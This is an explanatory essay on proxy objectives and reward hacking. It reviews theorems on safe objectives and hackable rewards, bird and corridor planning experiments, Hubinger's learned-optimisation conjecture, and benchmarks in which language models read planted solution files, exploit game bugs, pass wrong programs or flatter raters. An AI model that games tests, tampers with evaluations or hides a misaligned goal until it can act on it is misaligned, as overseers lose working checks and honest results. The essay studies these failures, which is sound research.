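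With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.33 bits. The objective then needs at least 23 bits if the attainability is one in ten, 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs) if it is one in a million, and about 290 gigabytes if it is one in a trillion. The baseline matters far less, since lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million makes the minimum less than four times as large. Whether a safe objective is practical therefore depends almost entirely on attainability.

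A simplified version of the proof shows where the factor 1/a comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and the rest are unsafe, and all of them are sorted at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer has to write the objective before she knows which. The agent knows which group is attainable and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.

If the objective contains no information, this outcome is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes an average of at least 2.33 bits per group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify safe outcomes in the others, so the designer has to provide this information for all million groups, even though the agent will use it for only one.

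If the designer can wait until she knows which group is attainable, she has to give information about that group only, and the minimum falls to only 2.33 bits. She could also inspect the agent's proposals one at a time and reject the unsafe ones, which would take about 100 inspections on average. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback of this kind as a way around their theorem, which covers only objectives fixed in advance. The designer must still recognise unsafe outcomes before they happen, but she has to check the consequences only of what the agent proposes.

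### Does every outcome need its own description?

The theorem assumes that outcomes have independent values, so knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences violate this assumption. For example, if we know that a designer objects to a blackout in Leeds, we can infer that she also objects to one in York.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it by sorting outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same value, and different cells have independent values. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of a whole cell, which can be higher than that of a single outcome. They argue that it may be no higher in practice. If the agent's actions have predictable results, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is exactly as attainable as a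 single outcome.

This assumption removes most of the benefit of generalising. Suppose instead that each outcome in a cell has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A cell of 1,000 outcomes then has an attainability of about one in 1,000, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. A cell of ten million outcomes almost certainly contains an attainable one, so the minimum is only about 2 bits. Which case is more realistic depends on the cells. "The lights stay on all year and nobody touches the safety limits" describes an enormous number of sensor records, and a competent grid operator can usually bring about one of them.

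Marklund and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem differently, by supposing that a full record of what happens to the grid software might take terabytes to describe and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to pick out something safe, which may be far fewer than a complete description takes. For the expression in brackets to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). That is conceivable if nearly all possible records are gibberish. A designer could normally exclude gibberish with a short rule, but the independence assumption doesn't allow for such rules.

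The theorem also assumes that the designer's wishes are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. In a real city, though, an agent could learn a good deal about what people want by looking at what they have built.

I would not take the 2.3 million bits, or any other figure from the formula, as an estimate for a real system. But the result shows that computing power cannot replace missing information about what the designer wants. The agent in the theorem already knows the environment perfectly and finds the best policy for its objective, which is why a bad objective is so dangerous.

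### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent optimises it only a little. They penalise the agent for moving away from the harmless policies it started with, and a number λ sets the proxy's weight relative to that penalty. For any limit on the information in the proxy, however strict, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ with which the agent does better than the useless robot, as long as some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law.

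When λ is very small, the agent makes starting policies with high proxy scores slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. The true value changes by approximately λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true value among those policies. A little information is enough to make this covariance positive. Because the agent stays close to its starting policies, it has little opportunity to find the disasters that stronger optimisation would reach.

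Like the guarantee for quantilizers, this relies on a safe starting point. The law establishes only that a suitable λ exists, not what its value is, and the improvement may be tiny.

### Qualities that nobody measures

Checks can cover every situation and still miss a harm if they measure the wrong thing. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people rewarded for performance shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same model to AI systems.

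Suppose an AI agent has 100 hours to make a program fast and secure, and each quality is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. The best plan is 50 hours on each, for a total value of 14.1. But the tests measure only speed. Wang and Huang assume that the agent partly shares its designer's goals and partly follows the tests. If it gives these equal weight, security counts half as much as speed. The agent then spends 80 hours on speed and 20 on security, and the total value is 13.4, a loss of about 5%. If it gives the tests 90% of the weight, security gets only one hour and the loss is 23%.

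Wang and Huang prove that some loss is unavoidable whenever the evaluation leaves out a quality, the agent responds to the evaluation, and each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. This "inevitable" loss means that the agent falls short of the best possible use of its time, but it may still do excellent work. A larger budget also helps in this example. With 400 hours, the agent would spend 80 on security, more than an ideal agent with 100 hours would. The model contains no actions that raise one quality by damaging another, and many of the worst proxy failures involve such actions.

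Unlike employers, AI developers can often compute how strongly an evaluation responds to each quality. Wang and Huang therefore propose an index that divides the weight an agent gives to a quality by the quality's true weight. If human raters tend to prefer pleasing answers to correct ones, for instance, user satisfaction will have a high index and accuracy a low one, so the developer can predict flattery before releasing the system.

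The index is useful for comparing qualities, but Wang and Huang go too far when they claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 will get too little effort. Suppose the tests in the example give speed a weight of 0.8 instead of 1. The index for speed is then 0.9, but the agent still spends 76 hours on speed, more than the ideal 50, because the index for security is only 0.5.

They also consider what happens as an agent gets more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a tenth of all pairs interact and developers build one check per tool, the checks cover 69% of the qualities with 10 tools, 17% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. Developers can do better if one check covers many pairs at once. For example, blocking all internet access covers every pair of tools that might together leak data.

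Wang and Huang's theorem shows that there is some loss from reward hacking, but not that the loss grows without limit as coverage falls, as they infer. In a version of the programming example with many equally important qualities and the same weights as before, the loss is about 5% when the tests measure half of the qualities, 3.5% when they measure a tenth, and 0.5% when they measure a hundredth, because the agent has fewer measured qualities to favour. If the evaluation instead depends entirely on that last hundredth, so that each measured quality counts for 100 times as much in it, the loss is about 80%. The share of qualities covered is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows how strongly the agent responds to the measured ones.

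They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go beyond exploiting gaps in an evaluation and start to degrade the evaluation itself, as the grid agent did when it altered the simulator. They analyse this only partly.

### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

A designer would not need these checks if the proxy never misled the agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigated when such proxies exist in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. If no such pair exists, an agent can never lower the true value by raising the proxy score.

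"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whose owner values the three rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If it counts the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, it is not hackable. This proxy misses some improvements, but it never prefers a worse set of clean rooms to a better one.

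The two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen with a probability of 90%, and otherwise doing nothing, scores 0.9 on the proxy on average and is worth 1.8 to the owner. Always cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose from all randomised policies, it can always find a change that raises the proxy score and lowers the true objective, unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or gives them all the same score. The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each policy is a point in a space, and each reward function is a slope over that space. If the proxy and the true objective slope in different directions, some small step raises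 the proxy and lowers the true objective. An agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can take that step. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies close to the best by the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness.

Skalse and colleagues show that when the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective and is not constant. They construct one by gradually changing the true objective into another that reverses one of its rankings. Two policies must tie before they change places. The objective at that point can serve as the proxy, because it ties policies that the true objective ranks differently but doesn't reverse any ranking.

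A digital computer can run only finitely many programs, so its set of policies is always finite, but this is little help in practice. To confirm that a proxy never reverses a ranking, the designer has to know how the true objective ranks the policies, and she is using a proxy because that ranking is hard to find out.

Being hackable is also a much weaker property than being dangerous. Suppose the robot's proxy gives the kitchen a weight of 0.99 and the other rooms a weight of 1. This proxy scores cleaning the attic 99.5% of the time higher than cleaning the kitchen every time, so it is hackable. But choosing the attic option loses only half a percent of the value of a room, and a robot that maximises this proxy will clean all three rooms.

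Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition treats a reversal as equally bad however likely the agent is to find the policies involved. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give no credit for doing so. They suggest that later research should count only reversals above a certain size, or weight them by how likely the agent is to encounter them. For now, they recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing the resulting policy before using it.

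### What a faster computer would change

These results describe different kinds of limits, and more computing power would relax only some of them. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase.

| Result | What is limited | Effect of a thousandfold increase in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Computation, if each check is a simulation | Checks can find harms that are a thousand times rarer |
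| Nayebi's bounds for perfect reasoners | Information the agents exchange | None |
| Nayebi's bound for sampling | Computation | The agents can handle about seven more states in the worst case |
| Marklund and colleagues' theorem | Information the designer gives in advance | None on the information needed, but a more capable agent may do more harm |
| Wang and Huang's theorem | Description: the qualities that the evaluation includes | More effort on every quality, in the same proportions in the square-root example |
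| Skalse and colleagues' theorem | Description: how the proxy ranks policies | None |

Even where computation limits the number of checks, the optimiser usually gets the faster computer too. In the opening example, the developer could then check ten million random plans instead of 10,000, but the optimiser could score ten billion. Those ten billion would include about 10,000 harmful plans, and the optimiser would still choose one of them if harm raises the score. The developer would find about ten harmful plans in her own sample. If those ten share a feature, she can test the optimiser's choice for that feature before anyone carries out the plan. But if each is harmful for a different reason, she has learned little more than how common harmful plans are.

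## Experiments with limited planners and with people

A chess program rewarded only for winning has little to guide it in the opening, because it can't calculate nearly far enough ahead to reach the end of the game. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, suggests that it may play better if its programmer also rewards it for capturing the opponent's queen. The programmer doesn't value the capture for its own sake, but capturing the queen usually helps to win, and the program can find a capture a few moves ahead.

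Simon saw proxies as a way for people to make decisions they could not otherwise compute. Computer scientists have tested the same idea on programs, where they can set exactly how far an agent plans and measure how well it does by the true objective.

### A robot with a short horizon

Suppose a robot stands at one end of a corridor and has to deliver a parcel five steps away. The delivery earns a reward of 10 and ends the task, each step subtracts 0.1, and standing still has no effect on the score. Before every move, the robot compares all sequences of moves up to a fixed length, its horizon. It then makes the first move of the best sequence, breaking ties in favour of the one that earns its reward sooner. With a horizon of two moves, no sequence reaches the delivery and every step lowers the score, so the robot never sets off.

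The designer now adds a reward of 1 each time the robot arrives at a landmark two steps along the corridor, and a reward of 2 each time it arrives at a second landmark four steps along. Walking to the first landmark brings 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot goes there. Continuing to the second brings 1.8, more than the 0.8 from stepping away from the first and returning to it, so the robot continues. It is then one step from the delivery, which would bring 9.9, so it makes the delivery.

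A robot with a horizon of three steps also reaches the second landmark, but there it calculates that stepping back, returning to the landmark for another 2 and then delivering would total 11.7, compared with 9.9 for delivering immediately. It steps back and returns, then faces the same choice and steps back again.

| Horizon | True objective only | With landmark rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Never moves | Never moves |
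| 2 steps | Never moves | Delivers in five steps |
| 3 or 4 steps | Never moves | Walks back and forth for ever |
| 5 or more steps | Delivers in five steps | Walks back and forth for ever |

The landmark rewards help at only one planning horizon. At horizons of five steps or more, they prevent the robot from delivering a parcel it would otherwise deliver.

Sorg describes a similar problem with a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for travelling in the right direction, and it went round in circles until they also punished it for travelling in the wrong one. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy in 1999. In the corridor, this means taking back each landmark's reward when the robot leaves it. Stepping away from the second landmark and returning then brings −2 + 2 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the robot has no reason to do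 it, and it delivers the parcel at every horizon of two steps or more. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which behaviour is best for an agent that can find the best behaviour. But Sorg found that other rewards work better for some limited agents.

### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, designers usually make the agent's reward the same as the true objective. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked instead which reward would make a given agent do best by the true objective. Sorg calls this the optimal reward problem. In a slightly simplified form, the answer is

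R* = argmax E[U(h)], over all rewards R that the designer considers.

Here h is everything that happens when the agent acts in its environment in pursuit of R, and U(h) is the value of h under the true objective. The problem resembles Russell and Subramanian's search for the best program that a machine can run, except that the designer varies only the program's reward.

If the designer includes the true objective among the rewards she considers, the best of them does at least as well as the true objective, on average and in the environment she has in mind. An agent that plans perfectly does as well as possible when given the true objective, so a proxy can help only by making up for some limitation of the agent. The right proxy depends on that limitation.

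### Birds, worms and four kinds of limitation

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this in five experiments. In the first four, a simulated bird hunts for worms on a small grid, and the true objective is to eat as many as possible. They scored each reward over 200,000 steps and averaged the scores from 200 runs.

The first experiment limits how far ahead the bird plans. Nine squares form three dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird knows where the worm is, but from the worst position it has to plan eight steps ahead to find any reward. If it plans fewer steps ahead, it often finds no reward and moves at random.

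Sorg and colleagues added a reward for doing things the bird had not done recently. If the bird last took the same action in the same situation c steps ago, it gets 1 − 1/c, which is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after 100. This reward does not depend on worms, but it keeps the bird from going over the same squares, so the bird comes within range of a worm sooner.

They searched for the best mix of the two rewards at each horizon from zero to nine. The extra reward made no difference at zero, where the bird acts at random whatever its reward, or at eight and above, where it plans perfectly. It helped a great deal in between, and in some cases a bird with the extra reward did as well as one that looked two steps further ahead without it.

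In the second experiment, the bird can plan as far ahead as necessary, but it notices the worm only when they are on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has already found empty. When rewarded only for eating, it tends to get stuck searching the same place, and eats fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. A bird that moves at random eats about 1,200. With the best mix of rewards, which weights novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, the bird eats about 14,900.

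The third experiment has a dark room, two squares long, in the middle of the grid. Inside, the bird can't tell one square from the other, and its model of the world doesn't allow for this. A bird rewarded only for eating keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a penalty for going where the bird's predictions keep failing. They also added a small reward for actions it has rarely tried, because its predictions are all poor at the start and it has to explore to improve them. With both, the bird learns to take the long way around the room.

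In the fourth experiment, a fan blows the bird away from the worm. On the fan's square, 95% of the bird's moves fail, and the bird's model leaves out the connection between the worm's position and the wind. When rewarded only for eating, the bird tries to push past the fan. The same two additions again lead it to go around the fan.

| Reward | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
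| True objective | 0.01 | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best proxy found | 74.5 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Reference agent | 115.3 | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The figures are worms eaten per 1,000 steps. For the hidden worm, the reference agent is one that remembers where it has looked. In the other two columns, it is the best agent that always avoids the trouble spot. The weights Sorg and colleagues found for the dark room also worked well with the fan, at 78.2 worms, so the proxy was useful in more than one grid.

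The first four environments were built to expose particular limitations. The fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a program must swing the tip of a jointed arm above a line by applying force at one joint. The true objective is to do this 50 times in as few steps as possible. The program learns by trial and error, and its memory groups similar positions. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every memory resolution except the coarsest. From many starting points, improving the reward helped more than improving the resolution.

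The gains in the bird experiments are very large because the bird's particular weakness is especially harmful in those environments, so one should not expect gains of that size elsewhere. It matters more that Sorg and colleagues checked every proxy against the true objective before adopting it, by running each candidate reward in the environment and counting the worms. A hospital can't check its proxies this way for harms that take years to appear or that its simulator leaves out.

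### When the best proxy reverses the designer's preferences

The best proxy for an agent can rank outcomes in the opposite order to the designer, as it did for one agent in Sorg's dissertation. The agent lives on a grid with a supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it past several barriers without eating it. It needs about 12,000 steps to learn this.

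Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward for each. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function gave a high reward for eating worms and a large penalty for eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but it would have died before the fish made up for the worms it had missed while learning. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function favoured fish and penalised eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. An agent that pursued the true objective didn't benefit from fishing until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps, because it took longer to learn.

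In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the reward for the shorter lifetimes is hackable because it reverses the ranking of fish and worms. Yet it is the best reward Sorg found for an agent with a lifetime of 20,000 steps. It depends on that limit, as the landmark rewards did. If the designer chose it for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and then left the agent running, the agent would keep avoiding fish long after fishing had become worth learning.

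### The cost of finding a good proxy

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) counts the computation used to find a proxy, which Sorg, Singh and Lewis did not. Its agents have two parts that share a fixed amount of computing time per decision. One part plans, and the other adjusts the planner's reward as it goes along, according to how well the planner is doing by the true objective. The paper compares these agents with ordinary ones that spend all their time planning for the true objective.

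In a small foraging world like the bird's, the two-part agent did better than an ordinary agent when each had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning further ahead for the true objective worked better, and an ordinary agent that looked 11 steps ahead acted optimally. In a larger foraging world, where the agents sampled possible futures instead of examining them all, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds.

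The method also worked in the board game Othello, which has about 10^28 positions. The true objective was to win, and the proxy rewarded the planner for each square it occupied, with weights that the agent adjusted over 30,000 games. At one setting the method nearly doubled the time per move, but the two-part agents still did better than ordinary agents with the same total time.

The results were worse in a simulated taxi service. Adjusting the reward as the situation changed helped when the taxi program already knew how its world worked and had less than about 4 milliseconds per decision. The same method did poorly when the program also had to learn how its world worked. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the planner's changing behaviour misled the part of the program that chose the rewards.

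These thresholds apply to small test problems run on 2012 computers. In the foraging world with a known map, though, a faster computer helps the true objective more than the proxy, for the same reason as in the corridor. A proxy that helps a weak planner is therefore worth reconsidering whenever the planner improves.

### Goals that are cheap to compute

The optimal reward problem has a rough parallel in evolution, because an animal can reproduce well without caring about reproduction as such. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that lives for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes. Its fitness is the amount of food it eats, but food appears in the boxes only in the second half of its life, and escapes unless the agent opens a closed box and eats at once.

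The best of the 54,000 rewards tested penalised hunger less at the moment the agent opened a box (−0.01 instead of −0.05). This led the agent to play with the boxes while they were empty, so it already knew how to find and open them when the food arrived. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents ate less because they did not stop to eat after opening a box.

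In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues apply a related idea to machine learning. Training adjusts a program until it scores well on a measure the designer has chosen. The trained program may itself be an optimiser, which searches for actions that serve some internal goal. The designer does not set this goal directly, because training selects programs by their results. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training may favour goals that require little computation.

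The main illustration is a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To see why she should not stub her toe, she would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers her chance of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need that calculation, because her evolved dislike in effect already reflects its result. She can use her thinking to plan how to avoid pain.

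The time saved by using a proxy can make up for the proxy being somewhat wrong. Suppose a program has 100 milliseconds to choose an action and can score one candidate per millisecond. If it pursues the true objective, it first needs 60 milliseconds to work out what serves that objective in its current situation, which leaves time for 40 candidates. If their true values are normally distributed, the best of 40 is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. A program with a ready-made proxy can score all 100, and the winner's proxy score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy's errors are also normal, the winner's expected true value is 2.51 times the correlation between the proxy and the true objective. The proxy therefore gives better results if the correlation is above 0.86. If the preliminary work takes 90 milliseconds, leaving time for only 10 candidates,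 a correlation of 0.61 is enough.

Hubinger and colleagues expect this pressure to be stronger in complex environments, where there is more to compute and there are more proxies to choose from. They also warn that although penalising slow programs might make training less likely to produce a program that searches at all, the penalty would favour a goal that takes little computation to pursue over the right one if such a program did arise.

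A program with the wrong goal may also behave well only because its computation is limited. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that can reach its goal by a simple strategy that suits the designer or by a complicated one that does not. At first the program finds only the simple strategy and passes every test. Once it has run long enough to find the complicated one, it stops behaving as the designer intended. The robot in the corridor changes similarly when its horizon grows from two steps to three.

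All this was a conjecture in 2019, and the argument for it is informal. Hubinger and colleagues say that no complete theory explains when a trained program's goal will differ from its designer's. The bird experiments support one step of the argument by showing that choosing rewards by their results can favour a proxy when the planner is limited. But Sorg and colleagues wrote a short list of possible rewards and searched it themselves. Nobody writes down the goal of a trained neural network, and it may be unclear whether the network has a goal in this sense at all. The experiments therefore can't show whether ordinary training would also favour a proxy.

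### People who stop thinking at a large loss

People cut their planning short too. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied where this happens. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Two keys led from each box to two others, and every move won or lost a known amount. The volunteers had between two and eight moves to win as much as possible overall. With eight moves, there are 256 sequences to compare.

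Some moves brought a large loss but could lead to a later gain of 140. A person can save effort by dropping a sequence from consideration as soon as it reaches the large loss. Huys and colleagues call this pruning, and in their three-move example it saves nearly half the work. They divided the volunteers into three groups, with a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, to vary how much pruning would reduce the best total a person could reach. Pruning made no difference to that total when the loss was 140, because some equally good sequence always avoided the loss. When the loss was 70, pruning reduced the total substantially, because a person who never looked past the loss would miss the gain of 140.

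Researchers can't observe pruning directly, so Huys and colleagues compared mathematical models of how the volunteers chose. A model in which people always look ahead to the last move matched 77% of the volunteers' choices. The best model matched 91%. In that model, people may stop looking ahead at any point, with a separate probability of stopping just after a large loss. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than at other points.

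The volunteers' dislike of losing does not seem to explain all of the pruning. They weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains of the same size, but a model that allowed for this still fitted better when it included pruning. Estimated pruning was about the same in all three groups, even though it cost the group with the loss of 70 the most money. If people made the best use of limited thought, as resource-rational analysis assumes, that group would have looked past the loss more often. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex. That seems a fair reading of these data, but people who never look past a loss have little chance to learn how much money they are giving up, and each volunteer took part for only an hour and a half.

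The same experiment contains a clear case of a misleading proxy. In one box, pressing one of the two keys lost 20 but led to a box where the next move could win 140. Volunteers correctly chose this key about 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the gain, and the other key would have won them 20, but they still took the loss about 40% of the time. The best model explains this by an attraction to boxes associated with high rewards in the past. Past rewards are a quick guide to a box's value, and a good one unless too few moves remain to collect the reward.

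Huys and colleagues varied both the difficulty of the problem and the cost of a shortcut, whereas the first bird experiment varied only how far the agent could plan. But because they did not pay the volunteers for a proxy instead of the true objective, their results can't separate two explanations of a bad decision in an organisation. A manager whose bonus depends on waiting times may adopt a harmful rota because she can't work out the harm, or because she has no reason to try. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could pay some managers for short waits and others for good care overall, and give half of each group a simulator that shows the harm. If the simulator improved the choices only of those paid for good care, the bonus would be the main cause of the other group's harmful choices. If it improved both groups' choices equally, the harm would come more from the difficulty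 of working out consequences.

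## Experiments with language models and imperfect checkers

A language model can write thousands of answers to the same question, and a program can score them all. Researchers can therefore search more candidates without changing the proxy, or change the checks without changing the model. This kind of control is much harder to achieve in studies of human managers. Many experiments on reward hacking, however, change several things at once because they compare easy tasks with hard ones, or one company's model with another's.

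### Optimising for a reward model's score

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how performance on the true objective changes as answers are optimised further for predicted ratings. Asking people to rate so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on labels from this model, optimised answers for a smaller model's score, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

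They used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They also used reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that its answers score higher. To compare the two methods, they measured how far each moves the distribution of answers from the original model's. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For best-of-n sampling, d is √(ln n − (n − 1)/n), which is 1.2 for 10 answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000, the largest number they drew.

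These curves fitted their results, where R is the gain in the true objective:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

A higher α makes the gain grow faster at first, and a higher β makes it shrink sooner. For best-of-n with invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers. The gain falls to 0.66 with 60,000 answers and reaches zero at about 24 million, roughly 160,000 times as many as at the peak.

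The true score peaked higher when the reward model had more parameters or more training data. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model during reinforcement learning did not raise the true score at a given distance from that model, so in this set-up the penalty worked like stopping training early.

The best-of-n experiment isolates optimisation pressure well, because the questions, the language model and the proxy stay the same while n increases. The true score rises and then falls, whereas in the model with independent normal errors it keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes such declines to kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, which is the extremal mechanism again. The experiment's weak point is that it replaces people with a large reward model, from which the small ones learned. If the large model does not penalise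 confident falsehoods, they will not be recorded as a loss.

### Drawing programs until one passes the tests

When a language model writes a program, tests can replace the reward model. The developer samples programs until one passes, then uses it. In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that repeated sampling can raise accuracy without limit only if the tests never pass a wrong program.

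Let s be the probability that a drawn program is correct, and f the probability that a wrong one passes anyway. If correct programs always pass, the share of passing programs that are correct is

s / (s + (1 − s) × f).

With s = 0.2 and f = 0.05, this is 83%. If the developer draws up to ten programs, she ends with a correct one 78% of the time and a wrong one 16% of the time. Drawing more brings her chance of a correct program closer to 83% but never above it, because the formula does not depend on n. A stronger model that gets 90% of programs right at the first attempt will always do better. Better tests would help, since reducing f to 0.005 raises the ceiling to 98%. Extra computation is therefore more useful here for checking than for search, provided that the new tests catch mistakes the old ones missed.

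Real tasks vary in difficulty, and this makes long searches worse. Suppose s is 0.5 for half the tasks and 0.001 for the rest, and f is 0.05 for all tasks. The easy tasks soon have a passing program. After that, most new passes come from hard tasks, where 98% of passing programs are wrong. If a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1 and returning no program is worth 0, the average value per task is as follows.

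| Most programs drawn per task | Average value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | −0.03 |

The best limit is four, even if computing costs nothing. Stroebl and colleagues found something similar on two benchmarks of short programming problems. They used the standard tests as the checker and much larger sets of tests to determine which programs were correct. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of draws was often below ten. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the standard tests, so even unlimited draws from a weak model could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

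Newer models show a similar gap between finding a good candidate and recognising it. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7, a language model acting as a programming agent, three times on each of 500 real software repair tasks. A single run solved 75.5% of the tasks on average, and at least one of the three runs solved 82.2%. When the same model chose which of its three runs to keep, it solved only 75.9%, at 3.5 times the cost. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single run solved 72.6%, the judge's choice 74.3%, and the best of three 80.6%. The judges thus recovered about 6% and 21% of the possible gain, and the first is well within the variation between runs. Success here is defined by the benchmark's own tests, which are also sometimes wrong.

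Gentle selection can still work with an imperfect checker. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for programming agents by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an example. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 grade whole programs written by various models, up to four per task, and compared the grades with the true measure, the programs' scores on the original tests. The average test score kept rising with the minimum grade, from 0.57 for programs graded at least 7 to 0.72 for the 30 graded at least 10. But the strictest standard kept about one program in thirteen, and nobody had optimised the programs to get high grades from this grader, so the result is weak evidence about a search over thousands of candidates.

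### Harder tasks

A shortcut saves an agent more work when the honest solution takes more work. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether models take shortcuts more often in such cases. They had five language models play text games with access to a small simulated file system, where they had planted shortcuts such as a file with the solution and a copy of the game's code with a bug in it. A program recorded every use of a planted shortcut, so the results do not depend on anyone's judgement of what a model was doing.

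The models played three games at five levels of difficulty: the word-guessing game Wordle with six guesses down to two, the Tower of Hanoi with three to seven discs, and a sliding-tile puzzle with 5 to 50 shuffles. The hack rate, or share of runs in which a model used a planted shortcut, rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. But each model played each game only ten times per level. If a model hacks in three of ten runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%, so the trend across many models and levels is better evidence than any single rate.

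Roth and colleagues also ran a larger comparison over 21 games at fixed settings. These are the rates for the same five models.

| Model | Read the solution file | Exploited a bug | Average over all four kinds of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 24% | 40% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 40% | 19% |

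The other two kinds of shortcut appear in two-player games, where a model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. The samples are again small, with about 55 runs per model for the solution file and 25 for the bugs. Even so, a model's rate of taking one kind of shortcut poorly predicts its rate of taking another.

A harder game does not always need more computation. Adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi does lengthen the honest solution, from at least 7 moves with three discs to at least 127 with seven, while the solution file stays equally easy to read. But limiting Wordle to two guesses makes it harder by restricting the player's information. The coloured feedback on the first guess can take at most 243 forms, so if there are 2,000 possible words, even a player with unlimited computing power will win at most about 12% of games. A model that reads the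 file in that situation may have no honest way to do well.

In the reverse experiment, Roth and colleagues made the shortcut harder to find by hiding the Wordle solution behind more directories and decoy files, and finally encrypting it. Hacking became less common at each step. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the instructions told them where it was, and never when they had to look for it. Together, the two experiments suggest that models respond to how much effort the shortcut takes compared with the honest route.

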